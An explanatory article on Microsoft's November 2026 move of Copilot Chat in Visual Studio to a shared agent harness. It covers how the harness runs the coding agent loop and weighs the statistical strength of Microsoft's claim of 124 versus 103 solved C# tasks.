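# Microsoft's November 2026 upgrade of Copilot in Visual Studio

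## What Microsoft changed in Visual Studio

On 10 November 2026 Microsoft replaced the software that runs Copilot Chat, the AI assistant in its programming environment Visual Studio. Dalia Abo Sheasha, a product manager on the Visual Studio team, announced the change that day in *Copilot in Visual Studio Just Got a Major Upgrade* (2026). From version 18.12 of Visual Studio 2026, the chat runs on the Copilot SDK, a package of code that several other Copilot products already use. GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, develops the package. The new chat is on by default. It uses the same AI models as the old one, and Microsoft reports that they now solve 124 of the 157 programming tasks in the company's own test, up from 103.

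Two days later, Sean Endicott reported the upgrade in Windows Central's *Microsoft upgrades Copilot for Visual Studio to reduce AI coding mistakes* as a way for developers to spend less time on an AI's errors. This is a larger claim than the one Microsoft tested, though it is a natural reading of the company's result. Judging it requires knowing what changed, because the upgrade did not alter the part that most people would call "the AI".

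### Visual Studio, Copilot Chat and the parts of an agent

Visual Studio is an integrated development environment, a single program in which developers write code, build it into an application, run it and find bugs. They use it mostly for large applications in C#, C++ and related languages. They group an application's files into projects, and the projects into a "solution".

Visual Studio Code, usually called VS Code, is a different product from Visual Studio. It is a lighter, free editor that developers extend with add-ons. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.142* lists downloads for Windows, macOS and Linux, while Visual Studio 2026 runs only on Windows. The two are easy to confuse here because VS Code was among the products already using the Copilot SDK when Visual Studio, the older program, adopted it in November.

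Copilot Chat is the panel in Visual Studio where developers ask Copilot questions or give it tasks. Microsoft says its uses include explaining code, generating tests, proposing bug fixes and drafting messages to accompany saved changes. The Visual Studio installer includes Copilot by default with every workload (a bundle of components for one kind of development), so many developers have the panel without having asked for it.

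The panel uses a model, an AI system that reads and writes text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the figures of 103 and 124. Companies measure the use of a model in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. A model cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The harness is the software around the model that selects what input the model receives, gives it tools, carries out its actions and limits what it can access. A coding agent is a model and a harness working together, in repeated steps, on a programming task.

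Microsoft swapped the harness and left the models alone.

An automated test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks whether the result is what the developer wanted. For example, if an online shop should empty a customer's basket after an order goes through, a test can place an order and report a failure if anything is still in the basket. Coding agents run such tests to check their own work, and Microsoft used tests to decide which of its 157 tasks counted as solved.

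### From preview to default

Before the November upgrade, Microsoft offered the new harness on the Insiders channel, where developers can try features ahead of general release. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Insiders release notes* (2026) list a new option in Copilot Chat, "Agent (Preview)", among the features of 9 June. Developers had to select it from the agent menu at the bottom of the chat window. Microsoft advertised it as smarter and "less chatty".

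On 28 July Microsoft announced the preview for the Stable channel, the ordinary edition that gets monthly updates. Mark Downie, a principal product manager, gave two reasons in Microsoft's *Visual Studio July Update* (2026). Microsoft expected the new agent to finish more tasks correctly at the first attempt, so developers would have to correct it less often. Users had also asked for Copilot to behave more consistently across products, so that a developer could start work in VS Code or the Copilot CLI (a version of Copilot for the command line) and finish it in Visual Studio.

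The second reason would have given Microsoft grounds to switch even if the new harness had only matched the old one on quality. A company that uses one harness in all its products presumably has only one to maintain and improve, and its users have one set of habits to learn. The decision to switch is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the new harness makes fewer errors, though this doesn't count against the test result.

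Abo Sheasha was also scheduled to present a conference session that same morning, titled *The New Brain Behind Copilot in Visual Studio* (2026). According to the abstract, the session would go behind the scenes of the rebuilt agent and cover "how we know the new one is better". So the team was already confident of an improvement more than three months before the November announcement, while the agent was still in preview.

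Microsoft changed the product's name between July and November. In June and July it wrote of the "GitHub Copilot SDK". On 28 October it introduced the harness as the Microsoft Copilot harness, and by 10 November Abo Sheasha was writing of the "Microsoft Copilot SDK". The two SDK names appear to refer to the same line of software, since the July preview and the November release both use the SDK that also runs the Copilot CLI, and GitHub still develops that SDK.

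Version 18.12 then made the new harness the default on 10 November. On 24 November, *Visual Studio November Update* (Downie, 2026) presented the harness again as one of the month's changes and added some details about the chat window.

Over the same months, Copilot gained other features that are easy to mistake for effects of the new harness. The July update added built-in "skills", packages of expert guidance for work with .NET (Microsoft's platform for C# applications) and Azure (its cloud service). They are off until a developer enables them. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's Git agent could review a developer's changes before anyone else saw them. The November update can also sort a large set of proposed changes into groups for a human reviewer. Any of these features might save a developer from an error, but Microsoft used its 157 tasks to compare the previous and new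 chat experiences, not to test these additions.

### Who gets the new chat

Developers on the Stable channel get the new chat with version 18.12, a routine monthly update. Neither November post mentions a separate purchase or installation. Abo Sheasha wrote that the chat is on by default, but Downie wrote two weeks later that it is on by default "for eligible accounts".

It is unclear what makes an account eligible. Eligibility probably doesn't depend on the price of the subscription, at least if Microsoft kept to its earlier practice. GitHub (2026) offered the preview of the agent in all Copilot plans, from the free one to Business and Enterprise. Eligibility may instead depend on a gradual rollout, or on settings that let a company's administrators hold back new features, but both are guesses. A developer who has version 18.12 but still sees the old chat may have an account that Microsoft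 has not yet included.

Some organizations will not get the new default chat for a long while. On the day of the upgrade, Damkewala (2026), in *Announcing Visual Studio 2026 LTSC 18.11*, introduced a Long-Term Servicing Channel for customers who need a fixed release. Microsoft will supply security and other critical fixes for version 18.11 on this channel until 14 November 2028, but does not plan regular feature updates. The new default begins at 18.12, so these customers will keep the old one unless they change channel. Damkewala recommended the Stable channel to anyone who wants new Copilot capabilities. Customers on the long-term channel may well still have the optional preview agent from the July update, because their version contains the features of 18.0 through 18.10 and the July update was 18.8 by the count of monthly releases.

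The change starts with a version of Visual Studio 2026, so developers still using Visual Studio 2022 do not get it.

It is unclear whether someone on 18.12 can go back to the old chat. The new agent is "on by default", which usually means a user can turn it off, and from July to November it was one of several choices in the menu. Neither fact establishes that the old chat is still available. A team that wants to keep it would be safer staying on the long-term channel, though the team would also go without the other new features.

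Making the optional preview the default also changes who uses it. In July, the users were people curious enough to open a menu and try an unfinished feature. Since November, they include developers who updated Visual Studio for other reasons and found that their assistant behaved differently.

### What the developer sees

Abo Sheasha illustrated the new chat with a question about eShop, a sample online shop that programmers use for demonstrations. Customers report that items are still in their basket after they place an order, and the developer asks where the code clears the basket after checkout. Copilot's answer follows the order through three parts of the application (the web shop, the order service and the basket service) and links to the relevant code. Below the answer, the chat shows the request's cost, in this case 9.0 credits.

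Microsoft says answers in the new chat are shorter and more focused. This is partly for comfort, but it also helps with code review. When an agent has edited several files, the developer needs to focus on the edits, and Microsoft argued in July that having less to read in the chat leaves more time to review them. A short answer can also leave out the one assumption that turns out to be wrong, so brevity helps only if the links and edits are easy to check.

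Developers can now also type a new instruction while Copilot is working on a task. Suppose the developer in the eShop case asks for a repair and notices, half a minute in, that the agent is editing the web page when the fault is in the service that stores the baskets. The developer can then redirect the agent before it makes more unwanted edits. This helps only if the developer is watching and notices the mistake.

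In the chat, Copilot now shows the results of its actions, where it used to list the steps it had attempted, according to Windows Central. This matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the work, because an entry such as "Ran the tests" does not show whether the tests passed.

For some tasks, the main agent delegates a limited part of the job to a subagent, such as searching a large solution for every place that touches the basket. This work is hard to follow if the subagent returns only its conclusion. In the new chat, each subagent has its own card that lists each step as it happens, so a developer can see where a wrong conclusion came from.

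Abo Sheasha described a case from the team's own work that shows the difference between the old and new chat more clearly than the list of controls does. A user had complained that Copilot's questions cut off long answer choices, and the team asked both chats for help reproducing the fault. The old chat gave instructions for doing it by hand. The new chat, which was running in the window that had the fault, reproduced it there. Microsoft picked this single case to show off the product, so it illustrates the kind of improvement Microsoft has in mind but is weak evidence of how often developers will see it.

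In the November upgrade, the chat shows the credits used by each request below the answer, so developers can see which habits are expensive. In June GitHub began to charge for Copilot by the number of tokens used instead of the number of requests, which meant developers could no longer track their spending by counting questions. Two questions of the same length can now differ greatly in price, because one of them may send the agent through dozens of files. Also in June, Microsoft updated the window that shows a developer's total usage and added warnings for users approaching their limit.

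In the post of 24 November, Downie also described separate tabs for conversations and smoother long sessions. Developers can now drag files into a prompt from Visual Studio's list of files or from Windows. Dragging files is a small addition, but some users have found it a nuisance to choose what the assistant should look at. In December 2025, Dani_S (2025) complained in *Visual Studio 2022 with GitHub Copilot Chat* that switching to the chat was slow, described opening the necessary files beforehand, and asked whether that was the right approach.

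The new chat also remembers, for each session, which conversation mode the developer chose and which tool permissions they gave. A tool permission lets the agent do a certain kind of thing, such as run commands on the developer's computer. Without this memory, an agent that runs the tests after every edit may have to ask for permission each time, and people who see the same question twenty times in an afternoon stop reading it. Remembering permissions avoids that irritation but also removes some checkpoints. The developer will no longer be prompted to reconsider a permission that was sensible for the first command of a session but may be less so for the fortieth.

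Most of these controls help a person notice an error, interrupt it or keep track of its cost. Whether the agent makes fewer errors in the first place depends on the harness, and Microsoft set out to measure that.

### What Microsoft claimed and what Windows Central made of it

Microsoft's central claim in November was that, under test conditions, the new chat solved up to 21 more coding tasks than the old one with the same model, and that it did better with every model the team tried. A task counted as solved only if its failing tests passed and every test that had passed before still did.

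Endicott wrote in Windows Central that developers judge an AI tool by whether it saves time, and that they often spend as long verifying AI-written code as they do writing code. An answer that is almost right can take several minutes of rewriting the prompt, correcting errors and double-checking. If Copilot gets more tasks right at the first attempt, Endicott wrote, developers should save "quite a bit of time".

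Endicott's reasoning is sensible, and Microsoft itself had promised less back-and-forth in July and argued that shorter answers leave more time for reviewing code. But the figures of 103 and 124 are counts of tasks, not of attempts or minutes. Using them to infer fewer attempts or less time requires at least two further assumptions, that the tasks in the test resemble the ones developers bring to Copilot and that developers spend less time checking an assistant that is right more often. The second may not hold, because a developer who cannot tell in advance which answers are wrong still has to check all of them.

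## How a harness turns a model into a coding agent

Microsoft credits the harness with the 21 extra tasks. Abo Sheasha defines the harness as everything around the model that turns text into work, including memory. With a definition this broad, it is often hard to tell whether the model or the harness caused a mistake. If the agent edits the wrong file, the chat window looks much the same whether the model passed over the right file or the harness never supplied it.

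### The editor, the SDK, the harness and the model

A request in Copilot Chat passes through four pieces of software. Visual Studio, the editor, holds the developer's solution and displays the chat. The SDK connects the editor to the harness. GitHub's documentation page *The agent loop* describes the SDK as a transport layer that carries the request to the harness and progress reports back, but does not control the work. The harness runs the agent's steps and calls the model, which replies to each call.

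Sources use different names for the harness. GitHub's page places the loop in the Copilot CLI, because the command-line program is also the engine for other products that use the SDK. GitHub's evaluation of the harness calls it a component of the SDK, and *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls it the Copilot runtime. The difference doesn't matter for the Visual Studio upgrade, since a product that adopts the SDK gets the harness with it. The harness is the important part of the upgrade, because a new transport layer alone would not enable Copilot to solve any more tasks.

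It is less obvious whether the harness or the model is in charge. According to Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents, the harness determines when to call the model and what to send it, interprets the reply and calls the right tools (quoted in Lubenheimer's *Copilot Studio Has Three Harnesses Now*, 2026). GitHub calls the same kind of software "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. I think the two accounts are compatible.

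The model's reply determines the next step, but the harness controls what information the model receives and what happens on the developer's computer after it replies.

### From request to answer

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) lists its contents as standing instructions on how to behave, the developer's request, an outline of the workspace (its languages, frameworks and open files), the conversation so far, the results of earlier actions, any custom instructions and notes from earlier sessions. The harness also declares the available tools, each with a description and a fixed format for requests. Kasper described VS Code in May 2026, so details may differ in the harness that Visual Studio received in November, but the general description matches GitHub's documentation.

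The harness sends all this to the model, which returns an answer, a request to use one or more tools, or both. A tool request is text and does nothing on the developer's computer by itself. To run a project's tests, for example, the model writes the name of the terminal tool and the command to run.

Next the harness validates the details of the request and, for some tools, asks the developer for permission. Companies that build on the SDK can add their own checks through "hooks", custom code that runs at set points in a session. GitHub's *Features* mentions permissions and auditing among their uses. Anthropic documents nearly the same loop for its own agent software, with hooks that can block a tool before it runs, so the general design is not unique to Microsoft.

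If the request passes, the harness runs the tool, captures the output (including any error message) and adds it to the conversation. Then it builds a new prompt and calls the model again. The model keeps no record between calls, so the prompt has to contain whatever the next step depends on.

Kasper calls each pass through the loop a round. GitHub calls it a turn, but Kasper uses "turn" for the whole exchange, from the developer's message to the final answer. In GitHub's example, a question about how a feature works in a codebase takes four rounds: the agent searches, reads the files it found, reads some more and answers. The loop normally ends when a reply contains no tool request.

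Real sessions are much longer. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyses a sample of Copilot use from June 2026 with 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls, or about 59 calls per session. There was nearly one tool execution for every call. The sample contained 95 trillion tokens, or about 125,000 per call, roughly the length of a novel. Few developers type more than a paragraph or two, so the harness presumably supplied most of the rest. This suggests how much the results can depend on the quality of the harness.

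### The full basket, worked through

In Microsoft's example of the shop whose baskets stay full after checkout, Copilot explains the code but does not fix it. Above the explanation, the chat shows that Copilot worked on 19 "tasks", probably searches, file reads and similar steps.

Suppose the developer then asks for a fix. The rest of this example, including the cause of the bug, is invented.

The first prompt contains the request, an outline of the solution and the name of the open file, BasketService.cs. The model outputs a request to search for code that deletes baskets. The harness runs the search and returns matches in the web shop, the order service and the basket service. Over the next two rounds, the model outputs requests for the relevant files, which show that the web shop sends the order to the order service, which then sends a message that an order has begun. The basket service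 deletes that customer's basket when it receives the message.

This fails because the message identifies the customer by account number, while the basket service stores baskets under login names. The service looks for a basket under the account number, finds nothing to delete and reports no error.

The model now requests an edit that adds the login name to the message. The harness checks that the developer has allowed edits, changes the file and returns a confirmation. The model then requests a build, in which the compiler translates the code into a working application and rejects code with inconsistent parts. The build fails because a second project also creates this message but doesn't supply the login name. The harness returns the compiler's error, the model requests a second edit, and the next build succeeds.

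Finally, the model requests an edit that adds a test, which places an order and checks that the basket is empty. The harness runs it along with the existing tests, and they pass. The model then writes a short summary of the fix without requesting a tool, so the loop ends.

### How a poor harness causes mistakes

Each part of the harness could have spoiled that repair.

A harness first selects the context the model will see. If it had supplied only files from the web shop, the model could not have seen the message or the code that receives it. A natural fix would then be to empty the basket from the web page after checkout, which would work for website customers but leave baskets full for customers who order through a mobile app. A better harness lets the agent search the whole solution and follow the order from one service to the next. Supplying every file would work poorly, because the few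 relevant lines would sit among thousands of irrelevant ones and a large solution would not fit in a prompt.

Editing tools cause errors of a different kind. In one common method, the model gives the harness a piece of existing text and its replacement. If the same line appears in two places, a poorly designed tool may change the wrong one. It is safer for the tool to make no change and return both locations, so that the model can specify one. Different tools also suit different models. According to Kasper, VS Code gives Claude models a tool that replaces text and GPT models one that applies a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add.

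Sometimes a tool fails in a way that a better model can't fix. In June 2026 Microsoft listed a fix for a fault in Visual Studio in which Copilot's terminal sometimes did not start waiting commands until the developer brought the terminal tab to the front. A model could request the right test and get no result until somebody clicked on the tab.

Building and testing catch mistakes in code that looks correct. Without a build, the agent in the basket example would have stopped after its first edit and described a sensible repair that did not compile. The model may also give up too early after a failed command if the harness doesn't return the full error. For example, the agent might run the tests from a folder that contains no project. If the harness returns only "command failed", the model may well report that the tests cannot run. With the full error, which names the missing project, the model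 can try again from the right folder.

Permissions affect this too. In a comment on a February 2026 Visual Studio post (Microsoft, 2026), a user named Alex Lambert asked for a dedicated tool for running tests, like the one for builds. The agent was using its general command tool, and Lambert no longer felt confident approving that tool for a whole session. Permission to run commands covers almost anything, while a test tool would need only a fairly narrow permission. A developer who refuses the broad permission has to approve each test run or not let the agent run tests.

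A model can read only so much at once, so VS Code's harness summarizes earlier rounds when the conversation gets too long. A developer might mention at the start that a warehouse system reads the same order message, and that the message's format must not change. If the summary omits this, the agent may fix the basket but break the warehouse system. A harness can reduce this risk by keeping such constraints outside the part it summarizes. Custom instructions work this way because the harness adds them to every prompt.

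Memory can also last between sessions. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft is previewing a feature that saves a user's preferences and patterns for later conversations. A similar feature for programmers might spare them from repeating explanations, but an old note about where the basket code is can cause errors once somebody moves the code.

A subagent's results depend heavily on how the main agent words the assignment. A subagent told to find "where the basket is cleared" may return the first place it finds, and the main agent may assume it is the only one. It would be safer to ask for every such place, with file names and line numbers, and to give the subagent read-only tools. The SDK also has a "fleet mode" that runs several subagents in parallel and coordinates them through a shared to-do list. Without something like that list, subagents could duplicate work or overwrite each other's edits.

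In *Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry*, Collier (2026) tested delegation in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Collier asked for a table of Ohio's ten largest cities and their shares of the state's population, with subagents splitting up the work. The log showed that the main agent passed the research to a subagent and that the agent ran Python code to calculate the percentages. Collier admits the task was trivial, but the log made it possible to check which agent had done what.

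The last part is the stopping rule. The simplest rule ends the loop whenever a reply contains no tool request, so a model that writes "I will now run the tests" without requesting the tool stops before the tests are run. This happens with Gemini models, which Kasper reports need reminders to call tools instead of narrating the call. VS Code can use "stop hooks", which inspect the agent's state and may make it continue, for instance if the build is failing. There are also limits, such as a maximum number of tool calls, to stop agents that keep repeating the same steps.

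In "autopilot" mode, where the agent works unattended, GitHub's harness requires the model to mark the task as complete. If the model stops without doing so, the harness inserts a message telling it to continue, to try to resolve errors and not to finish while steps remain. The harness does not send this message in ordinary chat. Even in autopilot, the completion mark records only the model's own judgement. GitHub states that the loop makes no hidden model calls to check whether the work is done.

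### The fault that Copilot reproduced in its own window

The loop helps explain the case of the cut-off answer choices. The fault appears when Copilot asks a question with long answers. The old chat explained how a person could get Copilot to do this, while the new chat asked such a question itself, presumably in the way it normally asks questions.

For that to happen, the model needed some indication, from the harness's instructions or the code it had read, that it was running in the program under discussion. It also had to request an action when a written answer would have seemed adequate. A harness can encourage both, but Abo Sheasha wrote that the team had not expected the result, so probably nobody had designed the behaviour.

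One successful run shows that the new agent can do this, but not that the harness made the difference, because the same model and harness can produce different results on two attempts. For this reason, GitHub ran each combination of agent and model at least five times on one of its benchmarks. Repeating the request ten times in each chat would have been more informative. It is also unclear whether the old chat's window had the fault. If it didn't, the old chat had nothing to reproduce there, and written instructions were a reasonable answer.

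### One harness for many products

Visual Studio joined a long list of products that use the harness. GitHub names the Copilot CLI, the GitHub Copilot app, Copilot code review, VS Code and Xcode (Apple's programming environment). *Microsoft Copilot harness across Foundry and Copilot Studio* (Nopanen, 2026) adds Copilot Studio and Copilot Code. On 28 October Microsoft also opened a public preview for companies that build their own agents in Foundry. There, Microsoft runs the loop and the customer supplies the knowledge, procedures and tools (Jeff, 2026, *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry Agent Service*).

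GitHub argues that an improvement to the harness benefits every product that uses it. A fault must also affect all of them, at least until they install a corrected version. But when millions of people use the same code, a fault that would take months to surface in one product may surface within days.

The harness supports more than 20 models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and Microsoft's own MAI family. Customers can also connect other models, including ones that run on their own computers. Kasper describes different instructions, tools and handling of the conversation for different models, which the VS Code team adjusts before each release, often with early access to the model. A feature called Rubber Duck has a model from one family review the work of a model from another, which might catch errors that a model would overlook in its own work.

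### The move from TypeScript to Rust

In 2026 GitHub also rewrote the harness, moving it from TypeScript, a language popular for web applications, to Rust, a language programmers often choose for speed. The harness now consists of more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to Jovanović, the work took about 14.5 weeks, and coding agents wrote most of the new code for roughly $120,000 in tokens. Stephen Toub led the work, while colleagues built the connections to the SDK and reviewed the changes. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) wrote that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

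The team replaced the old code piece by piece and kept releasing new versions throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports automated testing, human review and 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes that a team examines before accepting. If those batches contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Jovanović also notes that no human read all of the new code.

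In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust version ran 3 to 6 times faster as a separate program and 6 to 21 times faster inside the application that uses it, though running it inside the application was still optional in early October. Copilot's repairs are unlikely to speed up as much, because the agent still has to wait for the model, the build and the tests. Nopanen mentions the more modest benefits of less overhead per session and a shorter wait for the first words of a reply.

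The rewrite probably explains little of the gain from 103 to 124, because a faster harness sends the model the same prompt sooner. That could let a task finish before time runs out, but it would not find a missing file.

Version 2.0 of the SDK can't have contributed to the Visual Studio upgrade, because Microsoft announced it on 17 November, a week after the Visual Studio release. As Nikoletich and Sanderson explain in *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot SDK 2.0* (2026), services that hosted agents previously needed a separate container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs, for every session. Now one copy of the harness can serve many sessions. This matters mainly to companies that run large numbers of agents on servers, where each container adds delay and cost.

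### What was new to Visual Studio

The old chat had many of the parts described above. Lambert's comment shows that it could already build code and run commands in February. In April, GitHub announced a Debugger agent for Visual Studio that checked its fixes against the running program. The Plan agent followed in May. According to GitHub, it explored the code with read-only tools, asked questions and saved a plan as a file before any editing began. By July, the menu in Microsoft's screenshot also listed agents for testing, measuring performance and modernizing old code.

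The documented changes to Visual Studio are the shared harness, shorter answers and new controls for following and redirecting the agent. The shorter answers and new controls probably don't explain the test result, because a shorter answer doesn't repair code and a benchmark normally runs without a developer to redirect the agent. Microsoft says a better harness gets better results from the same model, which is plausible, but it doesn't specify which part of the harness was better.

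Several parts of the new harness could be responsible. It may find relevant files more reliably, return more useful errors, have instructions that suit each model better, or be more persistent. Microsoft writes in its Copilot Studio documentation that the shared harness "retries and finds alternative paths automatically", but it is comparing the harness with others in Copilot Studio, not with the old Visual Studio chat. If Microsoft ran its 157 tasks in autopilot mode, the reminders to continue may also have helped, and developers using the ordinary chat would then see less of the benefit.

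The new chat did better with every model Microsoft tried. This counts somewhat against explanations that depend on one model's quirks, such as a patch tool that suits GPT-5.6 Sol. It fits better with an improvement that any model could use, such as better search or fuller error messages, but careful tuning for each model would produce the same pattern.

Microsoft could identify the source of the gain by rerunning the tasks with one part changed at a time. The VS Code team already does something similar. When a proposed change to a tool or the standing instructions might affect the agent's behaviour, the team can build that version, run it through a benchmark and compare the results before accepting the change. Kasper says the detailed analyses stay private, so Microsoft may know more about the source of the gain than it has published.

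## What the test on 157 C# tasks measured

Microsoft's .NET team built the benchmark that produced the figures of 103 and 124. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the results. Abo Sheasha writes that the team took the tasks from issues (bug reports and feature requests) in real C# projects, and ran the old and new chat on 157 of these tasks.

The projects cover much of what people build in C#. Some use .NET Framework, the older, Windows-only form of Microsoft's platform, and others use its successor, .NET Core. Some use Azure or Aspire, a toolkit for applications made of several cooperating services. The projects also include desktop programs, some of which use WinForms, a long-established way of building windows, buttons and forms. Visual Studio's users maintain a great deal of software like this, but the best-known tests of coding agents leave it out. Mhatre,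 Bajpai and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *SWE-Sharp-Bench* that those tests had no C# tasks.

Mhatre and colleagues at Microsoft built a separate, public benchmark of 150 issues from 17 C# projects, which gives some idea of what such tasks involve. The correct fix changed about five files on average, compared with just over one in a standard set of Python tasks, and the median project had about 235,000 lines of code. Many of the issues were only a paragraph long. If the .NET team's tasks are similar, an agent has to search a large solution with little guidance and make compatible edits in several places. A harness can help with both, so the new harness probably had a good chance to improve the results.

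### What counted as resolved

Microsoft applies a strict rule that the failing tests must pass without any others breaking. Suppose a public library manages its loans with a C# program, and a librarian reports that the program charges a late fee for books returned on the due date. The program's developers have since fixed this and written two tests. One returns a book on the due date and checks that the fee is zero, and the other does the same for a renewed loan. Both tests fail on the old code, while another 300 pass, including one that checks that 20 cents is charged for a book returned a day late.

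The agent gets the old code and the librarian's report. It finds a line that charges a fee "on or after" the due date and changes this to "after". Both failing tests now pass, the other 300 still do, and the task is resolved. If the agent had stopped the program from charging fees at all, the two failing tests would also have passed, but the test for a book returned a day late would have failed, so the task would not have been resolved. A fix that worked for ordinary loans but not renewed ones would also fail, even if a developer could finish it in a minute. Even a perfect explanation of the bug would get no credit without an edit to the code.

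Under this rule, an agent that tries six edits and runs the tests after each one gets the same credit as an agent that succeeds at once. In its own harness benchmarks, GitHub gives the agent a single prompt and nobody steps in afterwards. If the .NET team did the same, a resolved task is one where the developer would not have needed a second prompt, which is close to what Endicott meant by getting a task right at the first attempt.

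If the agent could see the failing tests, it could keep editing until they passed, which is easier than working from a librarian's complaint. Abo Sheasha doesn't say whether it could see them when describing the test. The two chats presumably worked under the same conditions, so access to the failing tests would affect both totals more than the gap between them.

### One gain, several percentages

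Both chats used GPT-5.6 Sol for the published comparison.

| | Old chat | New chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 103 | 124 | 21 more, or 20.4% |
| Share of the 157 tasks | 65.6% | 79.0% | 13.4 percentage points |
| Tasks not resolved | 54 | 33 | 21 fewer, or 39% |

Windows Central reported that the new chat solved about 20% more tasks. It solved 124, which is 21 more than the old chat's 103. A reader could easily mistake the 20% for a rise of 20 percentage points, which would have required about 134 solved tasks. Failures fell by 39%, from 54 to 33.

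Both percentages are correct, and they differ because the old chat had nearly twice as many successes as failures. They differ much more when an agent resolves almost all of the tasks or very few of them. Improving from 150 to 153 resolved tasks would mean 2% more successes and 43% fewer failures, while improving from 10 to 15 would mean 50% more successes and 3% fewer failures. A company can therefore make a gain look large or small by choosing which percentage to report.

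Microsoft's *From generated code to trusted code with a unit-test agent* (2026) describes a July test of an add-on for writing unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation. Copilot completed 140 of 152 tasks with the add-on and 120 without it. Microsoft presented this as 63% fewer failures rather than 17% more successes, though it also gave the totals.

The old chat left about one in three tasks unresolved, and the new chat left about one in five. These failures are more relevant than the successes to a claim about time spent fixing an AI's mistakes, because the developer still has to deal with the unresolved tasks.

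### Whether chance could explain the gain

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so one chat could beat another by luck. Both chats attempted the same 157 tasks, which at least rules out one of them getting an easier set. Most of the tasks don't help tell the chats apart, because both chats solved them or both failed them. The comparison depends on how many tasks each chat solved that the other didn't.

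Abo Sheasha's description of the test gives the totals but not how many tasks each chat solved that the other failed. The new chat may have solved everything the old one solved plus another 21 tasks, or it may have solved 31 tasks that the old one failed and failed 10 that the old one solved.

Statisticians use McNemar's test for results like these. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a study of whether one AI model should check another's code, calls it the standard test for matched pass-or-fail results. If the two chats are equally good, each task that only one of them solved is like a fair coin toss, with the old chat and the new one equally likely to be the solver. The test's p-value is the probability that such coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one. Researchers conventionally take a p-value below 0.05, or one in 20, as a sign that luck alone is a poor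 explanation.

If the new chat alone solved *b* tasks and the old chat alone solved *c*, the usual approximation is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The square root is the typical size of the gap that coin tosses would produce, so z is the size of the actual gap divided by that typical size. A z of about 2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05.

In Microsoft's test, *b* − *c* is 21, but the number of disagreements is unknown. The new chat failed 33 tasks, so the old chat alone solved at most 33, which limits how many disagreements there could have been.

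| Only old chat solved | Only new chat solved | Both solved | Neither solved | z | p | Plausible average gain, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 103 | 33 | 4.58 | 0.000005 | 13 to 29 |
| 10 | 31 | 93 | 23 | 3.28 | 0.001 | 9 to 33 |
| 22 | 43 | 81 | 11 | 2.61 | 0.009 | 6 to 36 |
| 33 | 54 | 70 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.02 | 3 to 39 |

In the least favourable case, the two chats' results differ on 87 tasks. In 87 coin tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 9, and the gap of 21 between the chats is 2.25 times that. Coin tosses would produce a split this uneven about one time in 40. An exact calculation gives a p-value closer to 0.03, still below the usual threshold, so the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol passes the test whatever the split was.

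The least favourable case is also hard to believe, because it requires that at least one of the two chats solved each of the 157 real issues. Even if the two chats' results were independent, the split would be only about 43 to 22, the third row of the table. In practice, some issues are harder than others for any agent, which makes the two chats more likely to get the same result.

Other tests also suggest that Microsoft's two chats disagreed on far fewer than 87 tasks, or 55%. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran one model in two harnesses on 500 tasks and got the same outcome on 87.6% of them. Microsoft's chats cannot have agreed quite that often, since a gap of 21 requires disagreement on at least 13.4% of the tasks. Microsoft did publish the split for its July test of the unit-test add-on. The add-on alone succeeded on 21 tasks, plain Copilot alone on one, both on 119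 and neither on 11. For November, I would guess a split between the first two rows of the table.

The last column gives a 95% range for the average gain per 157 similar tasks. Ranges calculated this way contain the true average in about 95 of 100 tests. Even in the second row, the range runs from 9 to 33 tasks, so the test is much better evidence that the new chat was ahead than that it was ahead by 21 tasks.

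The split between tasks gained and lost would also help developers decide whether to accept the new default. The totals would be the same whether the new chat gained 31 tasks and lost 10 or gained 21 and lost none. But if it lost 10, the upgrade made Copilot worse at 10 real issues, and developers whose work resembles those issues have reason to be annoyed. If it lost none, developers have less to worry about in accepting the new default.

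All of these p-values treat the 157 tasks as independent, which may overstate the evidence. If 15 of the tasks came from one project that the old chat could not build, fixing that one fault could add several tasks to the new chat's score. Lewis checked for this problem in a comparison where the number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72. The p-value was below 0.0001 with each task counted separately, but the result was no longer statistically significant after Lewis grouped the tasks by project and corrected for the number of tests. Abo Sheasha does not say how many projects the .NET team drew on, so nobody outside Microsoft can make the same check.

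### What "up to 21" means

Microsoft tested several models of different strengths from different companies, and the new chat did better with all of them. Abo Sheasha gives the gain as "up to" 21 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 21, so no other model gained more. The description of the test has no figures for the other models, so each could have gained anywhere from one task to 21.

This matters to anyone who uses Copilot with a different model. In its July test, Microsoft reported results for three models on 45 .NET tasks. The gain from the unit-test add-on was nine tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, eight with Claude Opus 4.8 and five with GPT-5.5. A claim of "up to nine more tasks" would have been true, but it would have led a developer using GPT-5.5 to expect nearly twice the gain that Microsoft measured for that model.

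Reporting the largest gain also makes the p-value weaker evidence. If ten people each toss a coin 20 times, the most lopsided result will look surprising on its own, but with ten people a result like it is to be expected. *GameEngineBench* (2026) compares AI agents on 110 game-programming tasks. One agent beat another by 21 tasks to 8, with a p-value of 0.024. But that was one of 55 comparisons, and correcting for all 55 raised the p-value to 0.482, so the study recorded a tie.

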